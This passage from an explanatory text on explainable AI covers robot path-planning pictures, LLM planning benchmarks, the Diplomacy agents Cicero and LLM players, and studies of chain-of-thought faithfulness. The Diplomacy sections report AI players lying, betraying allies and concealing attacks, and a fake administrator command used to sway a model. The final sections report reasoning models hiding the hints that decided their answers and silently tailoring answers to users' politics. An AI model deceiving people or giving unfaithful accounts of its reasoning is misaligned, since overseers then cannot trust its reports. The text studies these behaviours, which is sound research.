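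A map with all the routes on it would show the supervisor that the two routes cross in B2, but not that the robots pass through at different times. A video would show the timing, but she would have to play it very slowly to be sure that no robots collide.

### Cutting the plan into pictures

Almagor and Lahijanian's remedy is to cut the plan into segments in which no two paths share a cell, and to draw a separate picture of each segment. For a plan with $T$ time steps, the cuts are whole numbers

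$$1 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_r = T+1,$$

and segment $i$ covers the times from $t_{i-1}$ to $t_i - 1$. The smallest $r$ that works is the plan's *index*, the number of pictures it needs. The plan above has index 2. In the first picture, Robot 1 drives from A2 to B2 while Robot 2 stands in B1. In the second, Robot 1 stands in C2 while Robot 2 drives from B2 to B3.

The definition has a small gap, because the step between two segments belongs to neither picture. If two robots illegally swapped cells in that step, neither picture would show it. The supervisor would have to compare the end of one picture with the start of the next, or let a computer check for swaps.

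Cutting a finished plan into segments is easy. A program extends the first segment until two paths touch, cuts there and starts again. This always gives the fewest segments, because no other way of cutting gets further with the same number. The running time is polynomial, which roughly means it stays manageable as plans grow, and the method works on the output of any existing planner.

Finding a plan that needs few pictures is much harder. Almagor and Lahijanian prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The problem is NP-complete even for two robots if the map can have one-way connections, whereas ordinary path finding for two robots takes polynomial time.

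A plan with few segments is hard to find because the search has to keep track of much more. With $k$ robots on $|V|$ cells, an ordinary search deals with at most $|V|^k$ combinations of positions, which is 144 for two robots on the 12-cell floor. A search for few segments also has to record which robot, if any, has used each cell in the current segment. That raises the limit to $|V|^k (k+1)^{|V|}$, or about 77 million for the same floor.

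### What fewer pictures cost

A different plan for the two robots could be shown in one picture. Robot 1 drives straight to C2, and Robot 2 goes around it through C1, D1, D2, D3 and C3. Their paths never touch, but this plan takes seven time steps instead of four.

Corridors make the conflict worse. If five robots drive nose to tail through a corridor of 20 cells, they need about 25 time steps. But each robot enters the cell that the one ahead has just left, so every time step needs its own picture. If each robot waits until the previous one is through, about five pictures are enough, but the plan takes about 100 time steps.

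On standard test maps, using fewer pictures usually lengthened the plan by less. Almagor and Lahijanian report 24 cases with two to eight robots, and in 23 of them the plan with the fewest pictures needed exactly one fewer than the shortest plan. The median increase in length was about 15%, and the largest was 65% (from 46 steps to 76). Since the shortest plans needed only two to four pictures, planning first and cutting the plan into pictures afterwards often works well enough. But these results cover only the cases that their slow search could finish.

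Cutting a finished plan into pictures works less well with more robots. *MAPS-X* (2020), which applies the idea to continuous robot motion, notes that it can't keep the number of pictures below a chosen limit. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, tested 30 robots on 33-by-33 grids. Plans from an ordinary planner needed roughly 24 pictures, while those from their best method needed about 6. The computing time was similar, but the robots drove further.

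So performance and explanation can conflict even in a system without a neural network. The planner's rules are equally readable in both cases, and the robots lose time because a person must be able to follow the result. How much the pictures help that person is less certain. Almagor and Lahijanian cite research showing that the brain detects crossing lines at an early stage of vision, but they didn't test the pictures on supervisors.

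### Why Robot 2 waited

A technician can see from the pictures that the robots won't collide, but has to look at how the planner found the plan to learn why Robot 2 waited instead of Robot 1.

Kottinger and colleagues build on a well-studied method called conflict-based search. It first plans a route for each robot as if the others weren't there. In the example, both robots then end up in B2 at time 2. The search splits into two branches, one that bans Robot 1 from B2 at time 2 and one that bans Robot 2. In each branch it makes a new route for the robot with the ban, and it keeps splitting until it finds a plan without collisions. (The version for fewer pictures adds bans on visits that make two paths touch within a segment. The fastest variant also treats the cells that other robots use in a segment as blocked for that whole segment, so it can miss plans that exist.)

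The result is a tree of bans that a technician can read. Here it has only two branches below the root, one in which Robot 1 waits and one in which Robot 2 waits. The combined length of the routes is the same in both, so the faithful explanation is that the two plans tied and the program happened to take the second. This is no more satisfying than learning that MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because of the rule numbers. A supervisor could plausibly but wrongly assume that Robot 1 went first because it was loaded.

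Checking a plan, inspecting the search and explaining the choice are therefore three different things. People can do the first two for this small plan, but the only reason they can give for the choice is the tie. In a tree with thousands of branches, a technician might take a long time to find even the tie.

### When the listener has a different map

A plan often puzzles people because their understanding of the situation is wrong, or at least differs from the planner's model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats an explanation as the difference between the planner's model and the listener's.

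Let $\pi$ be a plan that is optimal in the planner's model, and let $M^H$ be the listener's model. A complete explanation is a set of corrections $E$ that makes the plan optimal for the listener too:

$$\mathrm{cost}(\pi,\, M^H + E) = \mathrm{cost}^{*}(M^H + E),$$

where $\mathrm{cost}^{*}$ is the cost of the best plan in the corrected model. The aim is to find a small $E$, so that the listener doesn't have to read about differences that have no bearing on the plan.

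Suppose Robot 2 is alone on the floor and drives from B1 to B3 through column C. The supervisor expected it to go straight through B2. On the planner's map, B2 is closed for cleaning and D2 is closed for repairs, but she doesn't know about either closure. Telling her about B2 is enough to explain the route, because with B2 closed, the detour through column C is as short as any other route.

Chakraborti and colleagues also describe a simpler method, which lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan. This method is quick to compute, but in this case it would omit the closure of B2 because the robot never goes there.

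The planner also needs a model of what the listener believes. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) describes this model as an approximation that designers can base on past interactions. If the model wrongly lists the closure of B2 as something the supervisor knows, the explanation will omit the closure, even though it is the one fact she needs.

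The other assumption is that the planner's model is correct. If the cleaners left an hour ago and nobody updated the map, the explanation will contradict a supervisor who was right. The dialogue that Dennis and Oren proposed for BDI agents is better in this respect, because the agent and the user look for where their views differ without assuming beforehand who is mistaken.

### Language models against a symbolic planner

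Until recently, language models were bad at planning, so there was little reason to accept their opacity. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests how far that has changed by comparing three language models with LAMA, a symbolic planner from 2010, on 360 new tasks from eight areas, such as stacking blocks, running a lift and delivering packages.

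The tasks were written in PDDL, a formal language that specifies the objects, the starting situation, the goal and the actions, including when each action is possible and what it changes. Each language model received the task, two worked examples from other areas and a checklist of common mistakes, and had to write the whole plan without tools. LAMA ran for up to 30 minutes per task on one processor core and stopped at the first plan it found.

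A separate program, VAL, then checked the plans. A plan passed only if each action was possible when its turn came and the goal was met after the last action.

The researchers ran a second version in which random strings replaced all the names. A model could no longer rely on what it had learned about trucks or lifts and had to work from the formal rules. The renaming makes no difference to LAMA, which never uses the meaning of a name.

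| Planner | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA when the names made sense, but solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they didn't. Gemini solved almost as many tasks with meaningless names, though its reasoning was much longer. In four of the eight areas it solved more (28 instead of 21 with the blocks, for instance). Each model had only one attempt per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

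In a 2026 revision of the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu, a stronger symbolic planner than LAMA, solved 234. The best language model was ahead, but by less than a comparison with LAMA alone would suggest. Rudin's complaint about comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a modern neural network also applies to comparing language models only with LAMA.

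*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a much larger lead. GPT-5.2 solved all 96 problems in two areas, while the symbolic planners OPTIC and Fast Downward solved 53 and 20 within five minutes per problem. But its researchers deliberately chose problems that would be hard for symbolic planners. One of the two areas was block stacking, which a model can solve with hardly any search once it has learned a simple recipe that always works: put every block on the table, then build the towers.

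The language models also use far more computing power. LAMA needed one core and at most 8 GiB of memory, whereas Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

### Robots that move at the same time

Three of the eight areas in the 2025 study involve several robots or vehicles: painting floor tiles, exploring a planet and delivering packages. GPT-5 solved 51 of these 135 tasks and LAMA solved 77. But in these tasks a single planner moves one robot at a time, so they don't test the timing problem that made Robot 2 wait.

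The published results favour symbolic planners more clearly for path finding itself. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) found that language models could plan routes in an empty room but failed on standard maps with rooms or mazes. These were older models, but *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) still took their poor performance as its starting point.

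In a more recent test, *MASTraceBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, 157 path-finding tasks with a limit of 30 time steps. On average, its plans got 69.7% of the robots to their goals. This rose to 77.3% when three copies of the model made separate proposals and then debated them, which used about five times as much text. The best method reached 78.7%. A plan that gets two of three robots to their goals scores 67% on this measure, although a supervisor would have to reject it.

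By comparison, *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for path-finding programs, reports that the search planner LaCAM solved every instance with up to 2,500 robots, each within a minute. The maps were different and a frontier language model might do much better than Qwen3-32B, so these figures don't show how large the gap is. They do suggest that LaCAM is a better choice for this job than a small language model.

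Neural planners that don't work through language are more competitive. In one of GRACE's tests, on instances that every planner could solve, the neural planner MAPF-GPT-DDG found routes about 6% shorter in total than LaCAM's. It took 5.66 seconds on average, compared with about 0.01 for LaCAM. The better choice depends on whether the warehouse is short of driving time or planning time.

Language models may also be more useful for deciding which robot should go where. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), agents based on GPT-4.1 divided the goals on a grid among themselves and finished nearly as fast as with an optimal assignment. They did this with structured prompts that included the relevant quantities, so the models didn't have to work everything out from a map.

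### The same check for both kinds of planner

A validator checks a plan the same way whether LAMA or GPT-5 wrote it. If the warehouse only runs plans that pass, a language model's mistakes may waste the warehouse's time and money, but they won't cause the kinds of collisions the validator checks for. The model may still fail to find a plan when one exists. A program can also split a language model's plan into pictures, as it can any other plan.

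Suppose the supervisor asks why Robot 2 waited. A technician can find the tie in the search tree if conflict-based search made the plan, but if a language model made it, she has only an opaque network and perhaps some written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model produced the plan.

She can still answer a contrastive question about the plan itself, such as why Robot 2 waits rather than Robot 1. She makes Robot 1 wait instead, has a symbolic planner complete the plan, and finds that the new plan is just as long. Model reconciliation would also work, provided the language model's plan is optimal. Both methods can show that the plan is good, but neither faithfully explains the model's choice, because the model may have made Robot 2 wait for an unrelated reason, such as the order of the robots in the prompt.

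A validator also cannot catch errors in the task description. If nobody has recorded that B2 is closed, a plan that sends Robot 2 through B2 will pass, and the robot will drive across the wet floor.

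## Diplomacy: from a formal negotiation language to language models

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom runs a European power just before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 supply centres wins outright. Each player commands only their own armies and fleets, so they have to persuade other players to help.

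Every turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players, who can discuss whatever they like. Then all seven submit their orders at the same time, one for each unit. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. A fleet can also carry an army across water. If attacker and defender have equal support, usually neither unit moves. Players therefore need allies, but no agreement is binding.

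Suppose France has an army in Belgium and wants to take Holland, where a German army stands. The French army can't dislodge the German one alone, but England agrees to support the attack with its fleet in the North Sea, which would make it two against one. When the players reveal their orders, England has sent the fleet to Norway instead, and the French army stays in Belgium. How well we can explain England's decision depends on what kind of player controls England.

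### An offer in three-letter words

In January 2002, according to *DAIDE*, a page on the website Diplomacy AI - Albert, a group of programmers set up the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) so that their programs could play against each other. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* defines a negotiation language made of three-letter tokens. In this language, England's offer looks like this:

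```
PRP (AND (XDO ((FRA AMY BEL) MTO HOL))
         (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY BEL) MTO HOL)))
```

`PRP` marks a proposal, `AND` joins two parts that France must accept or reject together, and `XDO` stands for an order that a player will give. The first order moves the French army from Belgium to Holland, and the second has the English fleet support that move. France accepts by sending `YES` with a copy of the proposal. Afterwards, a program can check whether England kept its word by looking for the second order among the orders England submitted.

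The language is divided into levels. Level 0 has no negotiation, level 10 adds peace and alliances, level 20 adds specific orders, and higher levels add conditions, favours and questions. In the early years, programmers rarely used any level above 0.

Some tokens are less exact than orders. DAIDE describes concepts such as peace (`PCE`) as only vaguely defined, so two programs can agree on peace and still differ over whether a fleet next door breaks it. They can also differ over whether they have agreed at all. *Coding Press*, a set of notes on how the program Albert should handle messages, considers a player that answers a peace proposal with `YES` and then with `REJ` ("reject"). Albert was going to ignore the second answer, so it would have treated the peace as agreed after the other player had called it off.

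France can also send the token `EXP`, followed by the turn and England's earlier message, to demand that England explain its moves. The standard replies, none of which gives a reason, are that England is aware of the conflict, that it never sent the message, that there is nothing to explain, that it's none of France's business, or that it is sorry. The highest formal level adds `WHY`, which a player can use to question a statement or a proposal. The other player can answer with a further fact, a forwarded message or the token `POB`, meaning that the position on the board suggests it.

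So England can't say that Norway was worth more to it than France's goodwill. It can acknowledge that it owes France a favour, but the size of the favour must be clear from context. It also can't make an offer sound warm or reluctant, and tone matters a good deal when people decide whom to trust.

To learn why the fleet went to Norway, a technician would have to read England's program. She could do this if she had the code, because the older Diplomacy programs used hand-written reasoning. But they weren't strong players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first neural network trained to imitate human moves, using 150,000 games, was far better than the best hand-written agent. That comparison used a version of the game without messages, so it is evidence that the hand-written programs were worse at choosing orders, but not that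 they were worse at negotiating.

### How Cicero predicts and plans

Bakhtin and colleagues introduced Cicero, an agent from Meta that negotiates with people in English. They had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages.

Cicero first predicts what the other players will do. A neural network trained on the human games takes the board, the recent moves and the conversation, and assigns a probability to each set of orders. But *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that networks trained to imitate people often play worse than those people. Such networks can also pick up accidental links between what people write and what they do.

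A program can become very strong at chess by playing against itself. In Diplomacy, this method produced an agent that did badly among several human players, because its moves didn't fit what human allies expect. This is an unusual case in which an agent performs worse because people find it hard to understand.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore combined the two approaches in a method called piKL. It assumes that each player $i$ wants a good result but also tends to do what people usually do. The player's policy $\pi_i$ maximises

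$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected result given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, $\tau_i$ is the human-imitation policy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from it. The number $\lambda$ sets how much habit counts. The probability of an action $a$ is then

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

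with $Q_i(a)$ as the value of the action against the others' predicted play.

Take England's choice between supporting France and sailing to Norway. Suppose that people in this position keep such a promise 80% of the time, and that the values, given as expected shares of the final score, are 0.20 for support and 0.25 for Norway:

| England's action | Imitation probability | Value | piKL, $\lambda = 0.1$ | piKL, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
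|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support France | 80% | 0.20 | 71% | 3% |
| Sail to Norway | 20% | 0.25 | 29% | 97% |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the extra 0.05 multiplies the odds that England chooses Norway by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, and England will probably keep its promise. At $\lambda = 0.01$, it multiplies them by $e^{5}$, or about 148, and France should expect England to break it.

The value of each action depends on what the other players do, and their choices depend on England's, so piKL repeats the calculation over many rounds and averages the results. Cicero uses a range of $\lambda$ values to allow for different kinds of players. It also predicts each opponent's moves separately, based on its conversation with that opponent, because a player who is about to be attacked doesn't know what the attackers have told each other.

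Then Cicero plans its own orders. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$u_i(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003,$$

which leaves little room for habit. If people choose one action ten times less often than another, it loses only about 0.007 in the comparison ($0.003 \times \ln 10$). With the numbers in the table, Cicero would sail to Norway. It expects other players to behave roughly like people but does what it calculates to be best for itself.

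### From a plan to a message

Cicero passes its plan to a language model as an *intent*, a set of planned orders for itself and for the player it is writing to. The orders for itself are the ones it currently plans to submit.

For the other half of the intent, Cicero looks for orders that the recipient might plausibly give. They must be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely option, both in piKL's prediction and in a model of what people tend to propose at such a point. Cicero then chooses the ones that would help it most. If Cicero were playing France, the intent might contain its own move to Holland and the English fleet's support for that move. An imitation network adds likely orders for the following turns.

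The dialogue model, with 2.7 billion parameters, turns the intent, the board and the conversation into a message. Nobody had recorded the intent behind the millions of human messages needed to train it, so the researchers used another network to guess which orders each message was about. Before training that network, they removed the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied, because it would have learned to link those players' words to the wrong orders. On a small hand-labelled test, the guesses contained the correct orders 97% of the time.

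Expert players then rated messages from 126 game situations. When the model was given intents, 93% of its messages were consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83% for a model that saw the board but no intent. The experts had co-written the paper, though they didn't know which model had written which message.

Cicero runs each draft message through several filters before sending it. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense and rejected 53% of drafts in the tournament games. Another filter drops a draft if it makes Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test with only 20 drafts that contradicted the intent, it caught 65% of them. A third filter estimates how each of eight drafts would affect the recipient's moves and discards the worst three when the difference is large enough. It is meant to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to its target.

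Cicero recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message and submits the latest version at the end of the turn.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The researchers hadn't told the opponents that they were playing against a program, and no message sent during play indicated that anyone had noticed.

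### What an intent explains

If Cicero had been England in the example, researchers could look up the intent behind its promise to France in a log, which human players don't keep. The intent may have included the support, with Cicero switching to Norway only after a message from Russia. Or it may have included Norway from the start, and the promise was an error by the dialogue model that the filters missed. France would see the same broken promise in both cases, but researchers could use the log to find out which had happened.

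The messages also change to match when someone changes the intent. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the board fixed and gave the dialogue model three different plans for England. The model generated a request for Germany's support in Belgium when the plan sent an army there, and a question about whether Russia would mind when the plan sent the army to Norway. This counterfactual test is easy to run because the plan is a separate input.

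The researchers also varied what other players wrote. Cicero, playing France, had proposed ending a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that the English fleet would withdraw, and it pulled back its own fleet. When England refused, Cicero predicted an attack and kept its armies on the coast. In a third version, England demanded that France also give up two positions. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies at home, because its planner rated meeting the full demand as too risky.

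So a technician can follow a decision from a message to a prediction, a plan and a reply. But if she asks why England has an 85% probability of withdrawing, or why Norway is worth 0.25, she can trace those numbers only as far as a neural network. The piKL formula is one line long and anyone can calculate with it, but its inputs are opaque. The explanation "Cicero chose Norway because it had the higher value" is faithful, but no more helpful than the coffee agent's statement that it preferred kitchen coffee.

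The reasons Cicero gives in its messages are a worse guide to its decisions. An intent contains only orders, so if Cicero writes that it moved to the Channel because it feared an attack, the stated reason comes from the language model. Bakhtin and colleagues list explanations among the things that intents can't control. They also found that the model was bad at explaining complicated moves, and trained a filter specifically on faulty justifications. The planner is therefore a better place to look for Cicero's reasons than the messages it sends to other players.

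### Promises, lies and persuasion

Cicero's success led newspapers to credit it with a talent for negotiation and trickery. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in 24 games between Cicero and people who knew some of the players were programs. Cicero won 20 of the games.

The researchers wanted to compare what players planned, what they wrote and what they did. They took Cicero's plans straight from its intents, and asked the human players to enter theirs before each round of negotiation. The messages were harder to analyse, so the researchers trained a parser to detect promises in English by converting sentences into formal statements about moves. They started from the vocabulary of DAIDE, a language programmers had designed two decades earlier in which a computer could check promises.

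They counted a broken commitment when a player promised an order in a message and then didn't give it. They counted persuasion when a player gave an order that somebody had suggested and that wasn't part of their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments, share of messages | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
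| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, Cicero kept its promises better than people did, which fits its design, since it writes messages from the orders it plans to give. But only about half of the broken commitments that the parser flagged were real (precision 0.51), and the parser missed vaguer deceptions such as a false alliance. It also can't detect misleading silence. If a filter removes every draft that would reveal Cicero's plan to attack France, there is no broken promise to flag.

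The persuasion figures are more reliable, with a precision of 0.81. People were about twice as successful as Cicero at changing another person's plans.

The human players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges of lies, spotting only five of the 45 that people admitted to in messages to each other. Their suspicion of Cicero may have come more from knowing that programs were playing than from anything it wrote.

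People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of all human messages were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to people, but most human messages went to Cicero. About 5.3% of the messages people sent to Cicero were lies, compared with about 2.0% of those they sent to each other, so the relative gap is smaller but still clear.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much messages helped Cicero win by having copies of it play 180 games against each other, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. These copies sent normal English, only content about moves, or random messages from old games. The best condition gained only about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with an uncertainty range that included zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's intents explain its messages well, but this result suggests that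 its strength came mainly from planning and that the messages contributed little to its victories. Messages may matter more in games with people.

### Language models without a planner

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) dropped both the planner and the special training and let ordinary language models play the full game. A program describes the board in text, including each unit's neighbours, the nearest enemies and all legal orders. The model writes messages, a private diary and its orders. The record also labels each of the model's relationships on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

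(Other tests of language models leave out the conversation. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a model for the version without messages, and *SPIN-Bench* (2025) switched off negotiation to check whether models could play at all. Neither setting can show whether a model keeps its promises.)

Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small language model. Larger models tended to score higher, but the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. Because the opponents were small language models, the scores can't be compared with Cicero's results against people.

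The wording of the prompt strongly affected how the models played. With the original prompt, Mistral-Small ordered 58.9% of its units to hold, which means staying where they are. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt in three steps, ending with the claim that holding never wins and that units are "conquistadors, not castle guards", and the share of holds fell to 24.1%. With the same final prompt, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France instead of three. If a model given the final prompt attacks Norway, an explanation that mentions only the position on the board leaves out a major cause.

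A language model leaves more text for examining England's broken promise than either of the other players. A technician can compare the message sent to France with the diary and the orders. If the message promises support but the diary contains a plan to take Norway, the promise looks like a deliberate lie. If both mention the support but the fleet didn't give it, the model may have changed its plan or written the order wrongly. The program retries invalid orders and, if that fails, makes the unit hold, so a mistake in writing an order can look like a betrayal.

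Duffy and colleagues report that promises, scheming and betrayal appeared without special training. They also measured how aggressively four models wrote and how reliable they were as diplomatic partners. The models behaved consistently against similar opponents, but some changed dramatically against stronger ones. A model that has kept its word in 20 games against weak players may therefore not keep it against a strong one.

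Alliances may also have affected the results. The model o3 built up large forces while staying on good terms with its neighbours. In games without messages, it beat Kimi-K2, the other top model, by 3.1 points ($p = 0.021$) on a score that combines survival, supply centres and early wins. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 ($p = 0.79$). Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. That is possible, but one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two leads really differ.

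Replaying one moment of a game many times with a single change is a better way to find causes, and it uses about an eightieth as much text as replaying whole games. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to improve its standing. They tested each of six persuasion methods 20 times, with Mistral-Small playing all the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command to obey succeeded about as often as the best of these methods but shifted relationships more than twice as far.

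When a label changes from "enemy" to "friendly", the label alone doesn't show whether the cause was an argument, an apology or a line of text that no human player would take seriously.

This setup also doesn't require the orders to follow the diary, whereas Cicero submits its latest intent as its orders. Even when a diary entry about Norway matches the order, the model might have given the same order without it. A counterfactual test could check this by deleting the entry and rerunning the model. The next section covers similar tests that researchers have run on the reasoning language models write before they answer.

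## Do a language model's written reasons explain its decision?

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before it answers or acts. In current reasoning models it often runs to thousands of words, which the user may or may not see. Writing it helps the model, which produces a little text at a time and takes in everything written so far before it continues, so it can use intermediate results it has written down. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) likens the resulting text to what a tutor might say while helping a student.

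The same opaque network produces a language model's written reasons and its answer, and nothing guarantees that the reasons list what caused the answer. The reasons look much like the record MYCIN kept of the rules it had tried, but MYCIN printed rule 37 because it had just used that rule.

The model samples its reasoning first and then its answer, as the generative warehouse robots do. In the notation of *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), it samples the answer from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid p, c)$, where $p$ is the prompt and $c$ is the chain of thought. Because the answer depends on $p$ as well as $c$, something in the prompt can influence it either through the written reasoning or directly, without any sign of that influence in the text.

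*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The model correctly writes that the product is 6, but writes the sum as 2 + 3 = 23. It then concludes that 6 is greater than 5, so the answer is yes. If the model had used its written sum, it would have answered no, so the 5 must have come from somewhere else.

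### Planting a cause

For most decisions, nobody knows the causes in advance, so it's hard to check whether a model's written reasons leave one out. Researchers therefore introduce a cause themselves and check whether the reasons mention it.

Suppose a technician asks a model whether Mercury, Earth, Mars or Jupiter has the shortest day. In 20 runs, it gives the correct answer, Jupiter, 19 times and Mars once. She then adds "An astronomy professor told me it's Mars" to the question and runs it another 20 times. Now the model answers Mars 13 times. Five of the chains of thought for those 13 answers mention the professor. The other eight contain the argument that Mars must spin quickly because it is small and light.

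The professor's opinion clearly changed the answers, and most of the texts don't mention it. The technician would report that 5 of 13, or 38%, acknowledged the hint. About one of the 13 answers would probably have been Mars without the hint, but she can't tell which. This is a counterfactual test, like deleting the urgency from Robot 1's message, but she also compares the result with the written reasons.

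Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints can sway language models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some types of hint, as few as 25% of the models' texts acknowledged the hint, as Young recounts in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question but used one anyway. Still, Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often than other language models.

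Young ran a larger version on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. He paired 498 exam questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, a leaked answer key or a tag in the file's metadata. In 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. He then searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

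| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of the 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A person who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint, but the models differed widely. The hint appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, it appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer in 19.6% of cases.

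The figures for the chain of thought are probably too high. One of the keywords for a hint about an earlier answer was "consistent", which a model might easily write for other reasons, and a text can mention a professor without indicating that the answer depends on him. Young's definition may also lower the figures, because it counts any response that matches the hint's wrong answer, and some of those may be ordinary mistakes that the model would have made without a hint.

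### A hint in somebody's emails

Agents search files, read emails and call other programs, so their hints rarely come as a professor's opinion at the end of a question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how a hint arrives.

In one of their 100 scenarios, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model has information about the user's political views. This information is in either the user's message or a tool's output, and it is either a plain summary of the views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. The researchers checked whether the answer matched the user's views and whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter requirement than Young's, because mentioning the user's politics isn't enough.

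All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them state the decision more often.

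One weakness is that an answer can match the user's views by coincidence. Each scenario has a version for either side, so a model that always took the same side would match half the time. The observed match rate ranged from 43% to 58% across the conditions. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by including only cases in which the same model didn't take a side without the hint, but some of what they count as unstated tailoring may still be coincidence. The consistent direction across 15 models is more convincing than the exact rates, which also depended on which language model judged the texts.

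### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Planting a hint is only informative if the hint influences the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests are becoming less informative about frontier models, because these models increasingly ignore misleading hints. They propose testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it names what decided the answer. The readers in their test are other language models, not people. Winikoff's study of BDI agents lacked a test of this kind.

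One model first decides, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for another patient who differs in at most two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

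If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with scores from 11% to about 37%. The results were similar when the predictors got the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the actual score was 35.6%, and a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8%.

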